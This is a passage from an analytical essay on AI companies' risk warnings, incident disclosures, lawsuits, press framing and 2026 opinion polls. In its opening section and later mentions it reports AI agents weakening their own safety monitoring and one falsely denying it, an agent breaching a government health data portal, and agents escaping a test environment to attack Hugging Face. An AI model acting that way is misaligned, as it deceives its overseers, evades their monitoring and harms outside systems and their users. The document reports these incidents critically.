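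A company can also reveal its own failures. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more recent cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

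Such disclosures can show that a company's earlier assurances were wrong. If a company has said that its agents stay within their instructions or that its monitoring is reliable, one well-documented failure is enough to disprove that claim.

A disclosure is most informative when nobody else could have made it. Outsiders would probably never have learned that agents had weakened monitoring inside OpenAI, so publishing that case was better evidence of OpenAI's candour than confirming a break-in that the victim might have announced first.

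Voluntary disclosure can leave governments unaware of safety incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's health insurance system, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

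The owner of a breached system needs to know quickly, so that it can close the gap and warn anyone whose data is at risk. It can do both while the AI company is still working out what its agents did, which may take time, especially if they touched many systems. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and by that standard a delay of about three months is very long. Anthropic, too, was slow to tell American officials about incidents that affected government websites.

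The delay also affects how to read OpenAI's other statements. Between June and September, the company called for an international body to oversee AI, released a new model and joined Anthropic in urging caution. People who judged those statements at the time did not know that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government system. Even a complete and accurate disclosure, if it comes months later, is too late to help people who had to decide in the meantime whether to trust the company.

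Readers also can't learn much from the number of cases alone. A company that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that hardly looks, so 19 published cases could mean unusually bad agents or unusually good monitoring. The figure leaves out anything OpenAI failed to notice or decided not to publish. An embedded evaluator could help by checking the published list against the company's internal records. A law requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would make the numbers easier to compare, provided someone also checked how closely each company monitored its agents.

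### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The states still have to prove this. Most state attorneys general are elected and may benefit from suing companies in an unpopular industry, so their motives deserve the same scrutiny as OpenAI's.

American states have laws against deceiving consumers. In general, a state must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that customer would care about. Many states do not require proof that the company intended to deceive anyone, so a court can decide whether an assurance was misleading without deciding whether the executives who gave it were sincere.

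Courts can also force a company to hand over evidence, which embedded evaluators cannot do. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. If OpenAI's staff had warned that a version of ChatGPT was unsafe while the company told customers the opposite, this process could reveal the warnings. OpenAI could not withhold them just because they were embarrassing, although it could ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential.

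Court cases can reveal whether a company's public safety claims match what it knows, as they did with tobacco. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled with 46 states, most of which had sued them, and agreed to put internal documents from the litigation online. Researchers have since used those documents to compare what the companies knew about smoking with what they told the public.

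Lawsuits work best against precise claims. A court can check whether a company ran a particular test before releasing a model, but judges tend to treat a statement that the company takes safety seriously as ordinary sales talk. Like the fines in SB 53, lawsuits therefore give companies a reason to keep their assurances vague. Embedded evaluators can partly make up for this, since they can describe a company's precautions even when the company prefers to be vague.

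Consumer law is also better suited to assurances than to warnings. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT after reading that it was safe can point to a harm if the assurance was false. Someone who read an exaggerated forecast of human extinction would find it much harder to show a loss as a customer. American law also gives companies wide freedom in what they tell legislators. The state suits could therefore show that OpenAI overstated its product's safety, but they are unlikely to test the accusation that AI companies exaggerate danger to attract investors or win favourable rules.

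Even a strong lawsuit may reveal little if it ends early. Companies often settle without admitting fault, and the public may never see the documents they hand over. Other customers and legislators would learn far more from a settlement that opened the company's files, as the tobacco settlement did, than from a larger payment that kept them closed.

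## How the press frames the warnings

Most people learn about AI companies' warnings from the news, not from prospectuses, evaluators' reports or lawsuit documents, so journalists choose what they read first and who is quoted. Researchers use the term "framing" for the choice of what to make prominent in a story, which suggests how to read the facts. A report on Amodei's fear of losing control of AI could open with the danger, Anthropic's share sale or a senator's reaction, and be accurate in each case.

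Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe "framing contests" in which professionals, users and journalists each promote the frame they prefer. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals, and identified whether to speed AI up or slow it down as one of three main debates. They say there is still little large-scale research on how people talk about AI.

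### How researchers count frames

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) is a content analysis of eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. The researchers searched for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents, but not the abbreviation "AI", because it also turned up authors' initials. Of 2,594 articles, 1,588 mentioned AI more than in passing. Eleven trained coders recorded each frame in those articles, who expressed it and, for some frames, whether the speaker was for or against AI. The six categories of frame included progress, economic consequences, and "boon and bane", which covers predictions of both paradise and extinction.

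Coders can read the same article differently, so researchers have them code some articles independently and compare the results. A simple percentage of agreement is misleading when a frame is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders each find an extinction frame in 10 of 100 articles but have only five of those articles in common. They disagree about 10 articles and agree about 90, which sounds impressive. But coders who handed out the label at random, equally often, would disagree about only 18. A common measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

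alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − (10 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.44

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that Krippendorff recommends relying on results only at 0.8 or above, and drawing tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Zai and colleagues reached 0.70 for frames on a similar measure, so their counts are approximate.

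Software can read far more articles than people can, but it may not measure the same thing. When Zai and colleagues repeated their analysis automatically, politicians' share of the voices rose from 3.2% to 32.8%, largely because the software counted people named in an article as speakers. Language models may do better. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) used a Claude model, with no human coder, to code the frames of 300 articles three times, and reached an alpha of 0.849. That shows the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

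### Company executives as sources

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), the best-known early study of AI news, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined eight months of articles in six British outlets and concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, were the basis for six times as many articles as government sources and nearly twice as many as academic ones. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

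Later researchers also found many company voices in news coverage. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at who the New York Times quoted. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed coverage in 45 countries and territories for CARMA, a firm that sells media analysis to communications departments. The studies measured different things, so readers cannot tell from the table whether industry's share has grown.

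| Study | Coverage | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets over eight months | Articles based on industry sources | 33% |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles, 2020 to 2022 | Frames from business speakers, leaving out journalists' own | 36% |
| Barakat | The New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted who worked in commercial technology | 67% |
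| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, first half of 2026 | Leading commentators who were company executives | 55% |

The last figure combines chief executives (30%) with other senior executives (25%). It is less certain than it looks, because Sanchis's summary puts chief executives alone at almost half.

Articles about AI tend to be more favourable when they quote company sources. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Agreement between their coders was generally above 0.8. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product described, 71% emphasised benefits. The share was 46% when the journalist also quoted others, and 12% when nobody quoted had a stake. Part of the gap probably reflects the subject, since a story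 about a product launch is likely to be favourable and to quote the maker.

Journalists do more than repeat publicity, though. A fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still focused on costs, usually because the journalist added criticism. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 and found less hype than critics had supposed. But they also found that journalists presented AI as inevitable, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, and Magalhães thinks this served the large technology companies.

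Reporters were already in the habit of quoting executives, so when AI companies began to issue warnings, the press readily covered them. Anthropic's share of coverage about AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government, and points out that the company's message about safety had hardly changed. Reporters apparently found Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon more newsworthy than its essays about caution.

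### How often stories mention extinction or motives

Existential risk used to be a small part of AI news. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles and found the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence in only a few. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles by whether their main argument concerned short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risk became much more common, while articles about long-term risk increased modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

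Coverage of AI has become more negative and refers to danger more often. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles containing language about danger, such as warnings, weapons or deception, rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards. In CARMA's samples, negative coverage rose from 13% in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026. Of the 16 narratives Sanchis tracked, "AI as an existential threat" was not among the top four, which concerned productivity, guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race. That sample ends in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September.

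Researchers have rarely counted motive frames, meaning passages that explain a company's warning by what the company stands to gain. The closest category is Köstler and Ossewaarde's "ethical AI as fig leaf", the accusation that ethics is only a pretext for calming a sceptical public. It concerned the German government's AI strategy, and Zai and colleagues merged it into a broader category for ethics. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) examined whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal held responsible for ethical problems with AI, not why companies speak about those problems.

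Nobody can say how often journalists mention a commercial or political motive for the warnings, or whether they do so more than in 2023. To find out, coders would have to record whether each article suggests such a motive, who suggests it, and whether it appears before or after the warning itself. They would also have to separate news from commentary. Kayser-Bril's April 2026 column, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, is entirely about motive. It repeats the charge that the warnings are a distraction and contrasts the AI industry with tobacco companies, which asked for more research into the harm their product was already doing.

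### Three frames in the coverage of 2026

Some reports treat the warning itself as the news. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) led with Coxon's accusation and a senior colleague's reply that he was right. Readers of such a story will mainly wonder whether the danger is real.

Other reports treat the warning as a sales pitch. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 27 September opens with the question of what "tech titans" have to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. In the second paragraph, the reporter suggests two motives: political goals before the midterm elections, and the money that the companies and their investors could make from selling shares. The reporter describes what the chief executives said about the danger only after that, and gives Anthropic's reply in the seventh paragraph.

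The question is legitimate, and the reporter hedges the answer with "may" and "appear". But a reader who starts with the companies' possible gains has a reason to discount the warning before learning what it is. An article can also contain both frames. In its March report on frightening chief executives, Axios described the fundraising advantage first but later quoted a consultant, Paul Keary, on the executives' "intellectual honesty". A coder who had to assign that article a single frame would leave out the other.

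A third group of reports treats the warning as a political contest. Two days after Coxon resigned, Axios described AI companies as afraid of losing "full control of the politics" and listed politicians' reactions. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Readers of such reports learn who is gaining political advantage, but little about whether the warning is true. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* reports that left- and right-leaning American outlets prioritised different AI risks and described them in politicised language.

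### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown outside the industry when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. In seven posts on X that evening, he wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both were "gambling with our lives". Anticipating a common suspicion, he wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he wrote, executives and senior researchers toned down in the press what they told him in private.

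Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. By 13 September, Coxon's post had reached 169 million views (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). X counts how often a post is displayed, so the number of people who saw it was smaller.

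Chief executives had been saying similar things since 2015. One explanation for Coxon's greater reach is that he seemed to have nothing to gain. He was leaving a well-paid job and criticising both of the leading companies, so his warning was unlikely to be an advertisement for either. But Leike and Sharma had also resigned over safety, and their posts reached far fewer people. The press was also used to former employees as critics. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 56% of articles citing a former employee emphasised AI's drawbacks, compared with 30% of those citing someone still at a company. Coxon's apparent lack of self-interest may have helped his warning spread, but it cannot explain why it spread so much further than Leike's and Sharma's.

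Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei later wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Reporters usually get a denial when an employee accuses a company, but this time they had confirmation from people who still worked there and had some reason to keep quiet.

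Timing also helped. Sharma's resignation is the best comparison, because it came from the same company only seven months earlier. In those months opposition to data centres became a majority view, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, both moved to pause or restrict construction. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, which gave people a recent example of AI escaping control. Lichtenberg points out that Geoffrey Hinton did not have such a receptive audience when he left Google in 2023, because most people were still astonished by ChatGPT and data centres were not yet a political issue.

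The comparison with Sharma is imperfect because Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", while Coxon named two companies and a deadline, the end of the decade. Luck may also have mattered. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. One or two influential accounts can start a cascade by sharing a post early. True and false claims can both spread this way, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

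On balance, timing and the colleagues' confirmation explain the scale of the response better than Coxon's independence does. His independence may have mattered more to politicians, who could repeat his warning without appearing to promote Anthropic. But it did not keep motive out of the news for long. On 27 September, the Associated Press reported that the companies had treated his post as an opportunity to publicise their own safety efforts.

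### An experiment on wording

Critics of AI journalism often object to language that makes software sound human, such as "thinks" or "decides", because they believe such language exaggerates what AI can do. Journalists seldom use the strongest forms of it. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, of which 1,631 were mainly about language models. Of those, 45.5% presented the model as something that acts, but only 8.8% described it as having a mind.

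*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes opinions. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers had edited the texts into two versions with the same content. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about matters such as blame for harm, loss of control, jobs and safety testing.

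The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence that the wording affected one outcome, how well people thought AI would perform compared with human teachers.

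A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

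These results suggest that what an article says about AI affects readers more than whether it uses human-sounding verbs. Hou and colleagues caution that they tested only a single session and that small effects could build up over years of reading. They also did not vary the kind of framing in the Associated Press story. Researchers could test that by giving readers the same warning from Amodei under two openings, one about the danger and one about the share sale, and asking how much they believed him.

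## What the public believes about the companies and their warnings

Until researchers run such an experiment, polls are the main evidence of how the public interprets the companies' warnings. News reports about these polls often merge four beliefs: that AI is dangerous, that people can trust the companies that build it, that the companies' warnings are honest, and that outsiders should set the rules. A person can hold any one of these without the others. For example, someone may think Amodei honestly fears AI and still not want him to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

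### Fear of AI

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll from the same month in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. YouGov found Britons just as worried in December 2025. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a much lower figure from a poll by the magazine The Argument.

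| Poll | When | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | December 2025 | 1,287 UK adults | They are concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | More than 2,000 US adults | There is at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
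| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | They are concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the difference comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say that they are concerned about it and that it is not likely. The Argument also ran its poll before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so some of the difference may be a real increase in fear.

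Fear of extinction does not seem to influence people's votes much. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI. These respondents may doubt that any politician could prevent extinction, or they may seldom think about the answer they gave.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Amodei and Altman have warned about both, but their September statements were mostly about AI that escapes control.

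Public opinion of AI is poor in both the United States and Britain. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), of the Pew Research Center, surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that half were more concerned than excited about AI. A Pew poll in August 2026 found more scepticism than before, according to Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (2026). King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* reports that 41% of the British public were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The college surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found that women were less positive than men (*AI and the future of work*, 2026).

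### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac also asked Americans how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said a lot, while 21% said some, 29% said not so much, and 45% said none at all.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar figure for trust in businesses generally. In the survey, run with Bentley University, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications, so it does not measure trust in OpenAI or Anthropic. The share with at least some trust fell most among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20% in a year.

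This distrust goes back to at least August 2023, when 82% of voters in a poll listed by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules for AI, did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Voters can hold that view without thinking the executives are dishonest, just as most people would refuse to let surgeons license themselves without thinking surgeons are dishonest.

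### Support for outside rules

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and only 9% opposed it. Far fewer wanted companies to stop. Given four options for American companies, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

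*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is the Trump administration's main argument against slowing down.

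People can want AI regulated or slowed without disliking it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults conducted between 16 June and 19 July. Among those who used AI many times a month or more, only 29% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, but 63% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that in an August survey, 78% of people who used AI every day supported pausing or slowing its development, compared with 72% of all adults.

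People who want rules for AI do not necessarily trust the government to make them. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, and two thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, 2026). The demand for outside rules therefore seems to come more from distrust of the companies than from confidence in the government.

### Whether people think the warnings are honest

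Pollsters have paid much less attention to whether the public thinks the companies are sincere. The Politico poll comes closest to measuring this. Landymore reports that 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, and concludes that these sceptics are a "loud minority".

The figure does not fully support that conclusion. Landymore does not quote the question or say how many people were unsure, so the other 74% may include many with no opinion. Someone could also reject the phrase "marketing stunt" and still think the warnings dishonest, for example because they share David Sacks's view that Anthropic uses fear to win favourable regulation.

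In May, CBS and YouGov asked Americans why they thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make tasks simpler. Most Americans therefore attribute both selfish and helpful motives to the companies, much as the students in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues did. They probably see more than one motive behind the companies' warnings about AI too, but CBS and YouGov did not ask about those.

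Specialists have been harsher on a related question. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) found that 56% of computer science professors at leading American research universities considered AI executives somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation. A professor could doubt that a chief executive wanted to be regulated and still believe that the executive sincerely feared AI. OpenAI's lobbying since then has given that doubt some support.

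In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held small group discussions in which it played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

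For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The account persuaded people of both political leanings and horrified many. Most had never heard of the attack.

The comparison is imperfect because Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm was also looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. Still, its finding makes sense, because people who distrust Altman have reason to discount his word but can still accept an attack on a real company as evidence of danger.

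### Believing a warning from someone you distrust

Many Americans both fear AI and distrust the people who warn about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival and 74% said they distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must hold both views. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 54%.

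These views are compatible. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant tells the neighbours that a tank could explode, and then goes on filling it. The neighbours may believe the warning and even admire the owner's honesty, but they now have more reason to want an inspector at the plant and to doubt that the owner cares about them. Trust in a company depends on its honesty, its competence and its concern for other people, and a warning is mainly evidence of honesty. When the company is also creating the danger, the same warning can give people reason to doubt its concern for others.

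Combining two polls suggests how common this attitude is. If 74% of Americans distrust AI leaders and 26% consider the warnings a marketing stunt, then at least 48% distrust the leaders but don't consider the warnings a stunt. This estimate is rough because the polls used different samples and questions, but it implies that an executive who convinced every sceptic of his sincerity would still face a great deal of distrust.

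Claims that warnings build trust look weak against these figures, at least among the general public. Altman has been warning about AI since 2015, and in 2026 only about a quarter of Americans had even some trust in people like him. But the figure might have been lower still if the executives had said nothing. Quinnipiac also asked about AI leaders as a group, so its results could not show whether Anthropic had won people over with its candour while its rivals lost them.

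Actions may raise trust more than statements do. In a Just Capital survey, 55% of the Americans surveyed said that a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of daily users. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, questioned 1,000 adults online on 18 August 2026, but it did not choose them at random, and people are not always good at predicting their own reactions. OpenAI happened to announce the same day that it was pacing its model development. None of Quinnipiac's figures on trust, published six weeks later, exceeded 24%, but many people may not have noticed OpenAI's move. Most people in the Engagious groups had not heard of the attack that prompted it.

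A company that built public trust might weaken support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who saw greater risks or trusted the government more were more inclined to support it. These are correlations, and people who already opposed regulation may have been readier to trust the companies. But they suggest that warnings increase support for regulation while assurances reduce it. A warning that frightens people without making them trust the company leaves them wanting someone else in charge, as most Americans now say they do.

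### Distrust of AI without any warning

People are wary of AI even when the news about it is good. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) compared reactions to advances in AI with reactions to other scientific advances. In March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel were randomly assigned to read either about AI or about research that did not involve it. Each person read three short texts from news or science websites, one on language, one on medicine and one on dating. After each text, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they trusted the advance "based on the information provided".

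The table gives the difference in trust in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Subject | The AI text | The other text | How much lower trust in AI was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
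| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, about 89% of the people who read about brain chemistry would have trusted their text more than a typical reader of the text on chatbots trusted theirs. In medicine, the same calculation gives 59%.

Nikolova and Angrisani also asked whether each text made people afraid or excited, whether they understood it, and whether they thought the advance could benefit humanity. They then estimated how much of the gap in trust these four reactions could explain. In medicine, the reactions explained about 90% of the gap, mostly because people were less excited by the AI algorithm, and fear explained very little. In dating, the main reason was that people saw less benefit in companion chatbots. Fear mattered most in language, where it made up about a third of what the four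 reactions explained. These estimates are less certain than the gaps themselves because the researchers did not assign the reactions at random.

Male readers trusted the medical algorithm almost as much as the cancer treatment, but female readers trusted the algorithm about a third of a standard deviation less than the treatment.

The paired texts differ in more than the presence of AI. People may find a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner distasteful, whereas there is little to object to in a discovery about brain chemistry. The large gap for dating may therefore reflect reactions to Replika more than reactions to AI. The medical texts are a fairer match because both concern cancer, and the gap was small for that pair.

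None of the texts contained a warning from an AI company, so people do not need to be reading one to feel distrust. The participants may already have been suspicious, however. Major newspapers had covered the extinction statement ten months earlier, and the experiment cannot show where any earlier suspicions came from. It does suggest that talk of benefits will reassure people only when they want the benefit, such as a cure for cancer but not a chatbot they could date.

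Distrust extends to AI researchers. A PNAS Nexus study led by Dror Walter surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* gives the average scores on a five-point scale, where higher is better.

| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
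|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 to 3.60 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the public's values | 2.67 | 3.19 to 3.22 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26 to 2.33 | 2.85 to 2.93 | 2.99 |

ScienceBlog attributes the poor ratings mainly to fear of unintended consequences. AI scientists do receive their lowest score on that measure, but so do the other two groups. AI scientists also score roughly 0.6 points below scientists in general on trustworthiness, so people seem to doubt the researchers themselves as well as their ability to foresee accidents.

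The ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although far more people were using AI. Political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. People's choice of news was also a much weaker predictor of their opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists. This is only weak evidence against the view that press coverage of the warnings created the distrust, because almost all news outlets covered the warnings and readers of different outlets may have absorbed the same message.

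### Whether the warnings made people hostile

Some critics in the industry hold the executives responsible for the public's bad opinion of AI. *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, urges colleagues to avoid both hype and "fear mongering" if they want to deserve the public's trust. DeepLearning.AI teaches people to use AI, so it has its own reasons to want the public to feel good about it. Amodei has as much reason to deny the charge. In the August post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that such warnings had not "primarily caused" the public's view.

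Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues found that reading about catastrophe can make people more fearful of AI or lower their opinion of it. But outside a study, many people never see the warnings, and those who do may forget them.

Trends over time are a better guide to what happened in the country as a whole, but Our World in Data, a research website, cautions that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. Most polls are run only once, and Gallup and Annenberg are among the few organisations to have repeated the same questions.

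| Opinion of American adults | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | 75% before 2025, 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
| AI will affect the US negatively over ten years (Annenberg) | 42% in February and March 2026 | 39% in June and July 2026 |
| They oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49% in February and March 2026 | 61% in June and July 2026 |

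Public opinion of AI improved between 2023 and 2025, the two years after the extinction statement. If warnings of catastrophe were the main cause of hostility, opinion should have worsened. People may have tried ChatGPT, found it useful and stopped thinking about extinction.

The Annenberg surveys are even harder to reconcile with the critics' theory. Between the two waves, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, Altman asked for calmer rhetoric after the attack on his house, and both companies sharpened their warnings about recursive self-improvement. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly, a change that could easily be chance. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average response also hardly changed. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share who thought AI would do more harm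 than good in their daily lives, which stood at 53% after the loudest month of warnings so far.

Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points over those same months, far more than chance would explain. The share strongly opposed went from 31% to 44%, and opposition among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. Dislike of AI did not grow over that period, so it cannot explain the increase. People have local reasons to object to a data centre, such as its effect on utility bills, which does not depend on whether executives mention extinction. In the first wave, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility bills and only 14% expected a good one.

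Jobs are a more difficult case, because the executives' forecasts may have contributed to the fear. Between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of people who expect AI to reduce jobs rose six points, and Amodei twice predicted that AI could hit half of entry-level white-collar work. But about three quarters of Americans already expected AI to reduce jobs before he made that forecast, so he can have added only a little to that share.

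Among adults under 30, the share expecting job losses rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Personal experience might explain this, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young workers in exposed occupations. It explains less well why the share expecting job losses rose from 75% to 84% among people aged 45 to 59, since experienced workers had mostly kept their jobs. They were presumably reacting to what they had heard, whether from executives, employers or their own children. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reported that 41% of employed people were worried they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

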